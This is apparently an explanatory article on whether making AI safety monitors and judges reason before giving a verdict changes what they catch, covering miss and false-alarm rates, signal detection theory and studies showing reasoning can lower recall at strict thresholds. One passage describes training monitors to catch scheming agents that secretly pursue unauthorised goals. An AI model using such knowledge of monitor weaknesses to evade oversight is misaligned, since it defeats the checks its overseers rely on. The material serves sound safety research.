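# Does making an AI monitor justify its verdict change what it catches?

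## What a monitor is asked for and how its catches are counted

A monitor is a language model that reads a piece of text, or a record of what another AI system did, and decides whether to flag it. Companies place monitors between a chatbot and its users to stop unsafe replies, and developers use them to check the work of coding agents for cheating. A judge is a language model that scores an answer, picks the better of two, or ranks a list. Both give a verdict, which may be a label, a score or a ranking.

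Whoever sets up a monitor must decide whether to ask for anything besides the verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that a judge can also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Explanations take time and computing, and they give a human reviewer something to check. Having to explain may also change the verdict, in which case a monitor that has to justify its flags will catch different cases from one that does not.

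Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a quick way to clean a bathroom, and the reply recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The monitor receives the request, the reply and an instruction to decide whether the reply is unsafe. It should flag this reply but let through one that names the same two products to warn against mixing them.

### Five output formats

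Under a verdict-only instruction, the monitor writes only its verdict, such as "unsafe". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for monitors, used an instruction of this kind and one that also required quoted evidence for every flag.

A verdict-first monitor writes "unsafe" and then gives its reasons, in this case that bleach and ammonia together release a toxic gas. This order is attractive because it is fast. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a commercial safety filter that acts on the label as soon as it appears, after a median of 65 milliseconds for text. The explanation is finished at about 650 milliseconds, after the filter has already blocked the text or let it pass, and goes into a log for auditors.

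Reasons-first monitors write out what the reply recommends and what the mixture does before giving a verdict. This step-by-step text is called a chain of thought. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) has a reasons-first monitor predict from another model's chain of thought whether a harmful answer will follow. The monitor is told to think first, at any length, and then write "Final Prediction:" followed by "safe" or "unsafe".

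Evidence locking splits the work between two model calls. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) presents a version for judges. The first call reads two competing answers and records their strengths, errors and supporting evidence, with instructions not to pick a winner. The second call receives only that record and gives the verdict. For the bathroom reply, the first call would copy out the advice about mixing, and the second would decide from those notes without access to the reply. If the notes left out the ammonia, the second call could not take it into account. A monitor that lists evidence and then decides in a single call, with the source still available, is an ordinary reasons-first monitor.

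Finally, many recent models have built-in thinking, so they produce a long stretch of working before their answer even when the instruction asks for one word. This complicates any experiment on order, because a "verdict-first" answer may follow pages of thinking. As Singh points out, the order of the visible fields does not reveal when a reasoning model decided. A clean comparison therefore has to control the thinking too. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reasoning's Razor* by starting the model's output with an empty thinking section, which made it go straight to the label.

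### What can reach the verdict

Order matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give the standard notation: the model draws each token o_t from a probability distribution P(o_t | x, o_1, …, o_(t−1)), where x is the prompt and the remaining terms are everything the model has written so far. For a verdict v and a written justification r, the two orders therefore come down to

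- verdict first: P(v | x)
- reasons first: P(v | x, r)

Reasons that come after the verdict do not appear in the first expression, and they cannot change a verdict the model has already written. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out that a prompt that demands the conclusion first commits the model to an answer before it has produced the reasoning that would inform it. Reasons that come before the verdict can change it, but the notation does not guarantee that they do.

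The prompt x appears in both expressions and contains the instruction to justify, so that instruction can affect a verdict-first monitor's label even where the explanation cannot. This effect is hard to test for because almost any change of wording changes a monitor's scores. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven small and mid-sized open models on 15 versions of the same safety question about images. Every version required the label first, and only some allowed a short explanation or other text after it. The probability of "unsafe" for a given input varied across versions with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. Rewordings within a single output format produced 87% of that variance. A difference in results between one verdict-only prompt and one verdict-first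 prompt may therefore reflect little more than wording.

People can also be asked to justify a decision before they make it. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone else "accountability", and their experiments compare people who have this expectation with people who don't.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

To measure a monitor, a tester runs it on cases whose true status is already settled and counts four outcomes: bad cases flagged (hits), bad cases let through (misses), harmless cases flagged (false alarms) and harmless cases let through (correct passes). Yang and colleagues build their two main measures from these counts:

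- miss rate = misses / (hits + misses)
- false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)

Recall, or the hit rate, is one minus the miss rate. One study's test set pairs 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with harmless responses to the same tasks. Across most of the 22 models tested as monitors, a lower miss rate went with a higher false alarm rate.

That trade-off is to be expected if a verdict depends on whether a score passes a threshold. Chegini and colleagues obtain the score by stopping the model just before it writes its label, taking the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token, and rescaling the two to add up to one. For a monitor that gives its reasons first, they do the same once the reasoning is complete. By default, the monitor flags a case when the probability of "Unsafe" passes 0.5. Lowering that threshold produces more hits and more false alarms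 without changing the monitor's score for any case.

To measure recall at a fixed false alarm rate, the tester tightens the threshold until the monitor flags only, say, 1% of harmless cases, then measures the share of bad cases it still catches. In one of the tests by Chegini and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B models reasoned first and then judged whether answers agreed with their source documents. At the default threshold, they caught 82.9% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 17.3% of the sound ones. With false alarms held to 1%, they caught 35.4%. At these false alarm rates, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 173,000 of them at the default threshold and 10,000 at the stricter one, which is why operators care about recall at a low false alarm rate.

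### Seeing better or flagging more

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, splits a pair of rates into two numbers. It pictures each case as giving the monitor some amount of evidence of harm. Bad cases give more on average than harmless ones, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in units of their spread, and the flagging threshold c is where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains. The formulas are

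d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A higher d' means better separation of bad from harmless. A lower c means more flags of both kinds. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% would make z infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count first.

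Here is an invented example. A company tries two prompts for the same monitor on 1,000 bad replies and 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Bad replies flagged | 500 | 841 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 23 | 159 |
| z(hit rate) | 0 | 1 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −2 | −1 |
| d' | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 84% |

The reasons-first prompt catches 341 more bad replies, and its accuracy is ten points higher, but it is no better at telling bad replies from harmless ones. If the company loosened the verdict-only monitor until it also flagged 159 harmless replies, that monitor would catch the same 841 bad ones.

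Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Beyond Accuracy*, where five models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. The checkers read these justifications rather than writing their own. When the review excerpts did not say which restaurant they described, the checkers rejected 60% of sound recommendations that came with a detailed account, up from 39% with no account, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Yet d' stayed between 2.25 and 2.68 while c dropped from −0.94 to −1.59, which means the checkers had become more suspicious. The change was concentrated in the three open-weight models, and the two Claude Opus models moved much less. The flat d' should be read with some caution, because the checkers missed so few errors in every condition that their sensitivity is hard to measure. The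 paper calculates that, with equal numbers of sound and flawed recommendations, the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

Instructions have a similar effect on refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) counted a refusal as a flag and varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. Changes in d' were smaller and less consistent. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mostly on ten open-weight models. Asking a monitor for reasons also changes its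 instructions, so if it then catches more, a lower threshold is the first explanation to rule out.

### Comparing at the same false alarm rate

The formulas for d' and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and for language models they may not be. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested the assumption on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. If the curves are equally wide, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate) is a line with slope 1. Most of the slopes were between 0.5 and 0.8. With a slope of 0.6, moving the threshold so that false alarms rise from 2.3% to 15.9%, as in the invented example, would by itself lower d' by 0.4.

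Comparing hit rates at a matched false alarm rate avoids the assumption. Any gap that remains is a difference in detection, whatever its cause. Matching is needed because, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) write in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, "any monitor catches more by flagging more". They tested whether a monitor that reads a model's internal activations detects harmful prompts better than the model's own refusals do. They set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. At that threshold, the best-placed readings caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%.

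False alarm rates have to be matched on the same harmless cases. Weng and colleagues chose thresholds that kept false alarms within 5% on one image dataset, then applied them to another. With a single selected prompt per model, the false alarm rate on the new dataset ranged from 0.4% to 52.1%.

### When bad cases are rare

Test sets often contain about as many bad cases as harmless ones. Real traffic seldom does, and then the useful question is what share of the flags are correct. This is precision. If p is the share of all cases that are bad,

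precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

Suppose one reply in a hundred is bad and the company from the example checks 10,000 replies. The verdict-only monitor catches 50 of the 100 bad replies and raises 228 false alarms, for a precision of 18%. The reasons-first monitor catches 84 and raises 1,574 false alarms, for a precision of 5%. The verdict-only monitor is now more accurate, at 97% compared with 84%, although the reasons-first monitor was more accurate on the balanced test.

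When violations are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make many of a monitor's flags wrong. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for false citations, roughly 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms if 2% of entries were bad. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misbehaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are bad and calls a monitor informative if it catches at least three quarters of them and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that just meets both limits has a false alarm rate of about 2.8%.

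The kind of harmless case matters as well as the number. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector that scores a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the "hard negatives", harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks. The reply that warns against mixing bleach and ammonia is a hard negative, and a test set without such replies will understate a monitor's false alarm rate.

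## When writing reasons first makes the verdict more accurate

A monitor that has learned what bleach and ammonia do together can flag the bathroom reply without working anything out. Other replies take more effort to check. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever syrup to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. The reply gives the dose as 15 milligrams per kilogram and the syrup's strength as 120 milligrams per 5 millilitres, and recommends 15 millilitres. The child needs 12 × 15 = 180 milligrams, which is 7.5 millilitres, so the reply recommends a double dose, although nothing in it looks alarming. A verdict-only monitor has to detect the error within the computation that produces one short label. A reasons-first monitor can write down 180 milligrams, convert that to 7.5 millilitres, and then compare the result with the recommended 15.

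Written steps help with other checks in the same way. A monitor that compares a summary with its source can list the summary's claims and look for each one in the document. A monitor with a rubric (a written list of criteria) can judge one criterion at a time. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) includes a judge prompt that lists such steps for questions with a definite answer. The judge solves the question step by step, compares its result with a reference answer and with the assistant's answer, explains any differences, and only then writes "Correct" or "Incorrect".

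A designer can get a monitor to give reasons by asking for them in the prompt, turning on the model's built-in thinking, or training the monitor on examples that include written reasons. Researchers call all three "reasoning", but they work differently. A prompt changes only the instructions, built-in thinking adds long working that the model learned to produce for other purposes, and training changes the model itself.

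### Asking for reasons in the prompt

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of language models as judges, found that they often failed to grade mathematics because they did not know the correct answers. It proposed two remedies. A chain-of-thought judge answers the question before grading. A reference-guided judge writes its answer before receiving the grading prompt, which includes that answer as a reference. The reference-guided method cut the failure rate from 70% under the default prompt to 15%. Since the reference came from the judge itself, the judge must have been able to solve many of the problems it had misgraded. Solving the problem beforehand also keeps a confident wrong answer from misleading the judge while it works.

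Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared the two orders directly. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rate news summaries and dialogue replies on four qualities each, such as coherence, using prompts that differed in the output they requested. The table gives the correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and human ratings (Pearson's r, where 1 is a perfect match), averaged here over the four qualities.

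| Output requested | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Free text | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analyse, then rate | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Both prompts that required reasons did better than the number-only prompt on every quality. Most of the improvement came with "rate, then explain", even though the explanation comes too late to affect the rating. Analysing first added another 0.03 for summaries and 0.07 for dialogue. Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better, and advised only that ChatGPT should always explain or analyse when it rates.

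They suggest that a model that knows it will have to explain a rating tends to choose one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. The free-text results make this doubtful. The free-text prompt asked how good the sample was on a numbered scale, without requesting an explanation. ChatGPT mostly replied with a bare number, yet for dialogue these ratings matched human ones as well as the ratings it had to explain did. The number-only prompt may simply have been badly worded, a problem Weng and colleagues later measured in safety prompts.

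Chiang and Lee also had the model write one list of evaluation steps for the whole task, then gave it that list with every item. Agreement rose for three qualities of the summaries and fell for the fourth, fluency. For dialogue, it stayed about the same on three qualities and fell on the other. The steps often just paraphrased the instructions. Unlike the arithmetic in the syrup example, they contained nothing about the specific text being judged.

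Weaker models gained little accuracy from explaining their scores. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Which is better?*, tested small open models on the same collection of summaries. When they asked for a rationale as well as a score, the rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.347 to 0.351 for a model with 7 billion parameters and fell from 0.447 to 0.422 for one with 13 billion.

### Switching built-in thinking on

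The most detailed evidence in favour of reasons first concerns built-in thinking. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same judging prompt. Each model judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test set that records which answer is better, and saw every pair in both orders. The "Chat Hard" category contains pairs with subtle differences in quality, and "Reasoning" contains mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent, with extra rows for a non-thinking judge that received a rubric written for the category.

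| Model and mode | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, thinking off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B, thinking on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 0.6B, off, with rubric | 71.0 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| 1.7B, thinking off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B, thinking on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| 1.7B, off, with rubric | 87.3 | 49.7 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 4B, thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
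| 4B, thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |
| 4B, off, with rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |

Thinking raised each model's average accuracy by about ten points. A lower flagging threshold cannot explain this, because the models had to pick one of two answers and could not flag more of them. In signal detection theory, the accuracy of a judge that favours neither position is the share of the standard bell curve below d'/√2, where d' is the judge's sensitivity. By that formula, the 4B model's sensitivity rose from about 1.0 to 2.5 on Reasoning, but only from about 1.4 to 1.6 on Safety.

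Safety is the category closest to a monitor's work, and there a rubric helped the two larger models much more than thinking did. The rubrics described what a correct refusal contains and penalised both hedged replies that still gave harmful content and refusals of harmless requests. For the 4B model, a few labelled examples or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet also beat thinking on Safety. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to follow a specific policy. A model cannot work out from first principles what a company has decided to allow. They compared rubrics with thinking but did not combine them, so the table does not show whether a judge that reasons through the rubric item by item would do better still.

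Thinking also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the 4B model got 22.5% of pairs right only with thinking and 4.0% right only without it. On Safety, the figures were 6.2% and 2.7%.

Thinking took the 4B model only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as a direct verdict, depending on the category. Putting seven labelled examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from thinking. On Chat Hard and Safety, the smallest model scored below 50%, the score for guessing, even when it thought first.

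Jayarao and colleagues then tested the 4B model's resistance to irrelevant cues on 1,000 pairs. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue changes. When they swapped the order of the answers, consistency was 83.4% without thinking and 91.3% with it. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers (a test of bandwagon bias), consistency was 86.6% without thinking and 91.8% with it. Padding the worse answer with extra words changed the most verdicts, and thinking raised consistency on that test from 73.9% to 83.5%. Thinking also raised consistency by about five points when the prompt gave an answer's author a demographic identity or mentioned that the author volunteered at an animal shelter, but by only two when it attributed an answer to ChatGPT or a human expert. On Chat Hard, thinking slightly lowered consistency when the prompt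 named a supposed author. A judge can be consistently wrong, so these figures support the accuracy results but cannot replace them.

Thinking also helped the 4B model outside English. On a sample of a multilingual version of the test, it raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, again mostly through gains in Reasoning and Chat Hard.

### Which verdicts gain

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found the same division between tasks with somewhat larger models. They ran Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three judging tests with thinking on and off. Thinking greatly improved verdicts on mathematics and code, but verdicts on safety and factual knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. The researchers note that open models usually learn to think by training on problems with checkable answers, which does not explicitly target judging.

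Their review of individual cases explains much of the pattern. Thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or reconcile several criteria. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and it did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. Larger models also had less room to improve, because even without thinking they judged better than smaller ones.

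Thinking used 3.4 times as many tokens as judging without it on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, and 11.2 times as many on a general dataset. The increase looks smaller because Jayarao and colleagues counted all computation, including reading the two answers, which a judge has to do in either mode.

Prompted explanations also matter less for some stronger judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared judges that explained first with judges that gave only a verdict. They had no answer key and measured whether a judge contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped, and whether its preferences among six answers formed a single ranking. When the answers differed widely in quality, most judges were less consistent without an explanation. When all six came from the same capable model, the effect depended on the judge's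 ability. Qwen3-30B's performance worsened by 52% without explanations, whereas DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved.

Feng and colleagues also found that having the judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers cut self-contradictions by 16.1%. They infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, from low to high also made it slightly more consistent.

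Studies of frontier models in 2026 suggest that thinking has limits there too. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five of them with thinking on and off. Agreement among the models hardly changed, at 0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Thinking made three of the five more consistent when the demographic details of a case changed, and it made none less consistent. Because these are moral questions, the study measures agreement and consistency, not accuracy. "Thinking" also covers very different amounts of reasoning, since Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

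More reasoning may not remove the errors that models share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language models with Jev, a specialised decision model, at grading against rubrics. On 84 items where Jev was confidently wrong, the language models' median verdict matched Jev's every time, at both medium and high reasoning effort. The answer key may sometimes be wrong when such different judges contradict it. Where the key is right, the judges share a mistake that more reasoning did not correct.

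### Training a monitor on reasons

Developers can also train a model to reason about the specific task it will perform. GuardReasoner labels harmful requests and replies, and Lynx checks whether an answer agrees with its source document. Both learned from examples in which a stronger model had written an analysis to go with the label, and both write their own analysis before the label.

A more elaborate method from 2026 trains monitors to catch scheming, where an AI agent secretly pursues an unauthorised goal. The monitor sees only the agent's actions, such as commands and file edits, and not its private reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the training examples, using a written specification of what to flag and how to score it. For each record, it cites specific actions, gives the best innocent explanation and the best explanation that assumes scheming, and weighs the two before assigning a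 score. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the reasoning is based on the evidence and includes a serious case for both explanations, and only the best examples go into the training set. The monitor then learns to produce this analysis from a short prompt that omits the specification.

The resulting monitor, based on Qwen3.5-27B, detected scheming in six unfamiliar sets of records better than prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller prompted commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better still but cost much more per case. Most of the improvement came from imitating the written analyses, and subsequent reinforcement learning added little.

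These results cannot be credited to the reasons alone, because the trained monitor also saw up to 8,700 labelled records that the prompted models did not. A proper comparison would use a monitor trained on the same records with labels only. When Gemini's score disagreed with the true label, it tried again with guidance based on that label, so some of the example analyses the monitor learned from were written with help from the correct answer. The main measure covered false alarm rates up to 20%, a much wider range than the one in which Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning can reduce a monitor's recall.

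Reasoning-trained judges have a mixed record too. Feng and colleagues compared JudgeLRM, a pair of judges trained to reason by reinforcement learning, with the models they were built from. On the harder answers, the 7B judge contradicted itself on 64% of pairs, compared with 82% for its base model, but the 3B judge did so on 76%, compared with 69% for its base model. M-Prometheus, another family of trained judges, did better than JudgeLRM at both sizes, with 53% and 49%. Feng and colleagues suspect that JudgeLRM picked up biases from its training data and that the smaller model was more prone to overfit to them.

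### When the score did better first

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, found that OLMo2-32B, used as a judge, agreed more closely with human ratings when asked for its score before its explanation. They needed a judge to rate hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2 on fluency, toxicity, relevance to an instruction and the presence of a given concept. The prompt they started from asked for the explanation first. Because they needed only the score, moving it to the front also reduced the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10.

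The finding appears in an appendix, without figures for the explanation-first version, so the size of the difference is unknown. The researchers did the human ratings themselves. The score-first judge agreed closely with them on toxicity, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). It gave exactly the same score on 172 of 200 texts and was never more than one point away. On relevance to the instruction, kappa was only 0.46.

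The result is still plausible, because these ratings require little reasoning. A reader can see at once whether a short passage is fluent or mentions carrots, and writing an explanation can lead the judge to a less accurate score. Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when their judges brought irrelevant considerations into simple comparisons.

Easy and hard cases usually arrive together, so Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small model that decides for each pair of answers whether the judge should think. On data like its training data, the router matched and often exceeded the accuracy of a judge that always thinks, using roughly half the compute. On unfamiliar test sets, it still did better than choosing at random which pairs the judge should think about. Routing would be harder for a monitor, because the router has to choose which cases need thought before the monitor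 has thought about them. The reply about the bleach would probably stand out, but the one about the syrup looks routine until someone does the arithmetic.

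## How reasoning makes a monitor's scores more extreme

Reasoning has improved accuracy mostly in tests where a judge picked one of two answers or a monitor flagged cases at its default threshold. An operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred harmless replies needs a stricter threshold. How many bad cases the monitor catches then depends on how well its scores rank the cases, especially near the top. Reasoning pushes those scores towards 0 and 1. In most tests so far, a monitor that reasons first catches fewer bad cases at a strict threshold than the same model answering immediately, even when its overall accuracy is higher.

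### How one chain fixes the score

Just before writing its label, a verdict-only monitor might give "Unsafe" a probability of 0.56 and "Safe" 0.24, which rescale to a score of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. A reasons-first monitor has already written a chain of thought r by that point, so its score is p(unsafe | x, r), and a second run might produce a different chain and a different score. The monitor's overall view of the case is the average over every chain it could write, weighted by how likely each one is:

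p(unsafe | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(unsafe | x, r)

(This average describes the monitor when it reasons. It need not equal the score the same model gives without reasoning.)

Suppose a monitor reasons about a borderline reply before scoring it. In seven of every ten runs it concludes that the reply is unsafe and gives a score of 0.99, and in the other three it gives 0.01. The average is about 0.70 (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70), but no single run gives that score. An operator who sees 0.99 from one run cannot tell this reply from one that would score 0.99 on every run.

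*Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that once a thinking judge has written its chain of reasoning, the probabilities over its possible ratings are sharply peaked. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, traces the effect to the text of the chain. As a chain converges on a conclusion, the matching answer becomes easy to predict, and each further mention of that answer raises its probability. For example, when a monitor has just written that a piece of advice could poison someone, "unsafe" is the obvious next word. The probability of "unsafe" then reflects how well the label fits the chain, and the chain may be wrong. In the image study, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones, and the scores became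 worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) models the process as early commitment, in which the AI settles on a hypothesis at the start, later text tends to agree with it, and its stated confidence rises with that agreement. In this account, whether the answer is correct depends only on the initial hypothesis, so a longer chain adds confidence without adding accuracy. Confidence can rise within each chain even though longer chains went with lower confidence in the image study, since harder questions probably get longer chains. The assumption that a chain never changes the initial hypothesis is harder to accept, because reasoning overturns many of the verdicts that models give without it.

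### Recall with reasoning on and off

Chegini and colleagues measured how this affects detection. They tested each model with and without reasoning on two tasks. In the safety tests, which used nine sets of cases, the models judged whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply was safe. In the source tests, which used six sets, they judged whether a reference text supported an answer to a question. The models were ordinary Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, three open models that reason by default (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1), and models trained to write an analysis before the label.

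The table gives percentages for some of them. Recall is at a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Recall, off | Recall, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, trained | Safety | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Lynx-8B, trained | Sources | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sources | 81.7 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 |
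| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Sources | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
| K2-Think | Safety | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| K2-Think | Sources | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Safety | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Sources | 81.4 | 85.0 | 51.3 | 35.0 |

Across all 19 combinations of model and job, reasoning raised accuracy in 16 and lowered recall at 1% in every one. The losses ranged from about one percentage point for K2-Think on sources to 26 for the trained Llama on safety. Lynx-70B, the larger version of Lynx-8B, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. (Most of the Lynx-70B results on one of the six source sets duplicate those of the 8B model, so its averages are slightly off.)

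Whether reasoning helps depends largely on how strict the limit on false alarms is. At a 5% limit, the trained Llama still did better on safety without reasoning (62.6%) than with it (46.0%). Lynx-8B did about equally well either way at 5%, and at 15% it caught 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. Reasoning therefore suits a source checker when many false alarms are acceptable, such as when its flags only trigger a second check.

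The trained Llama is the most striking case. Before training, it caught 29.5% of unsafe cases at the 1% limit with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training on GuardReasoner's written analyses cut the rate with reasoning to 13.8% and raised the rate without it to 40.0%, so the trained model ranked the most suspicious cases much better when it didn't reason first.

With reasoning, most of the trained Llama's safety scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for cases it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of them fell between 0.3 and 0.7. To see when the scores became extreme, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model give its label, and read the score. For one harmless request, the probability an untrained Llama-3-8B gave to "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% at the end.

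The average curve for false alarms climbs in the same way, for both jobs and several models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a harmless case counts as a false alarm only if its score ends above 0.5, so some rise was likely for any case that started low. Comparing these curves with those for correctly flagged cases would show whether confidence rises as fast for wrong verdicts as for correct ones. *The Cost of Reasoning* makes that comparison for questions about images and finds that it does.

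### Tests where reasoning helped

The pattern reverses on CovidQA, one of the six source sets. With false alarms limited to 1%, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning and 70.6% with it. DeepSeek-R1 and K2-Think gained about as much. Chegini and colleagues point to QwQ-32B's false alarm rate with reasoning, which was only 2.4% at the default threshold. Few harmless cases had high scores, so lowering the rate to 1% reduced recall only slightly.

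The results were very different on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, comparing or similar steps over a passage. DROP resembles the fever syrup reply. Reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on DROP from 54.7% to 80.4%, but recall at 1% was 7.0% without reasoning and 6.4% with it. At the default threshold, the reasoning monitor wrongly flagged 31.2% of sound answers. Tightening the threshold enough to remove nearly all of these false flags also removed nearly all of the correct ones.

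Reasoning can lower recall at 1% even when the default false alarm rate is low. On HaluEval, another source set, reasoning gave QwQ-32B a default false alarm rate of 5.9% but lowered its recall at 1% from 66.2% to 45.9%. Recall at 1% depends on whether the remaining false alarms score as high as the correct flags.

The worst result came from XSTest, a safety set built to catch monitors that flag too much harmless content. With reasoning, the trained Llama flagged 97.4% of the harmful replies and 17.9% of the harmless ones at its default threshold. At the 1% limit, it caught none of the harmful replies, compared with 78.2% without reasoning, because its highest scores no longer separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

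Chegini and colleagues changed "Can Hurt Recall" in the study's title to "Hurts Recall" when they published it at a conference in March 2026, but the original wording fits the CovidQA results better.

### Why extreme scores alone cannot explain the loss

Polarisation, the usual explanation for this loss, does not fully account for it, because stretching the scores while keeping them in order does not change recall at a fixed false alarm rate. Suppose three replies score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 without reasoning, and 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 with it. An operator who used a threshold of 0.75 can move it to 0.995 and flag the same reply. Recall can fall only if some cases change order or end up with equal scores.

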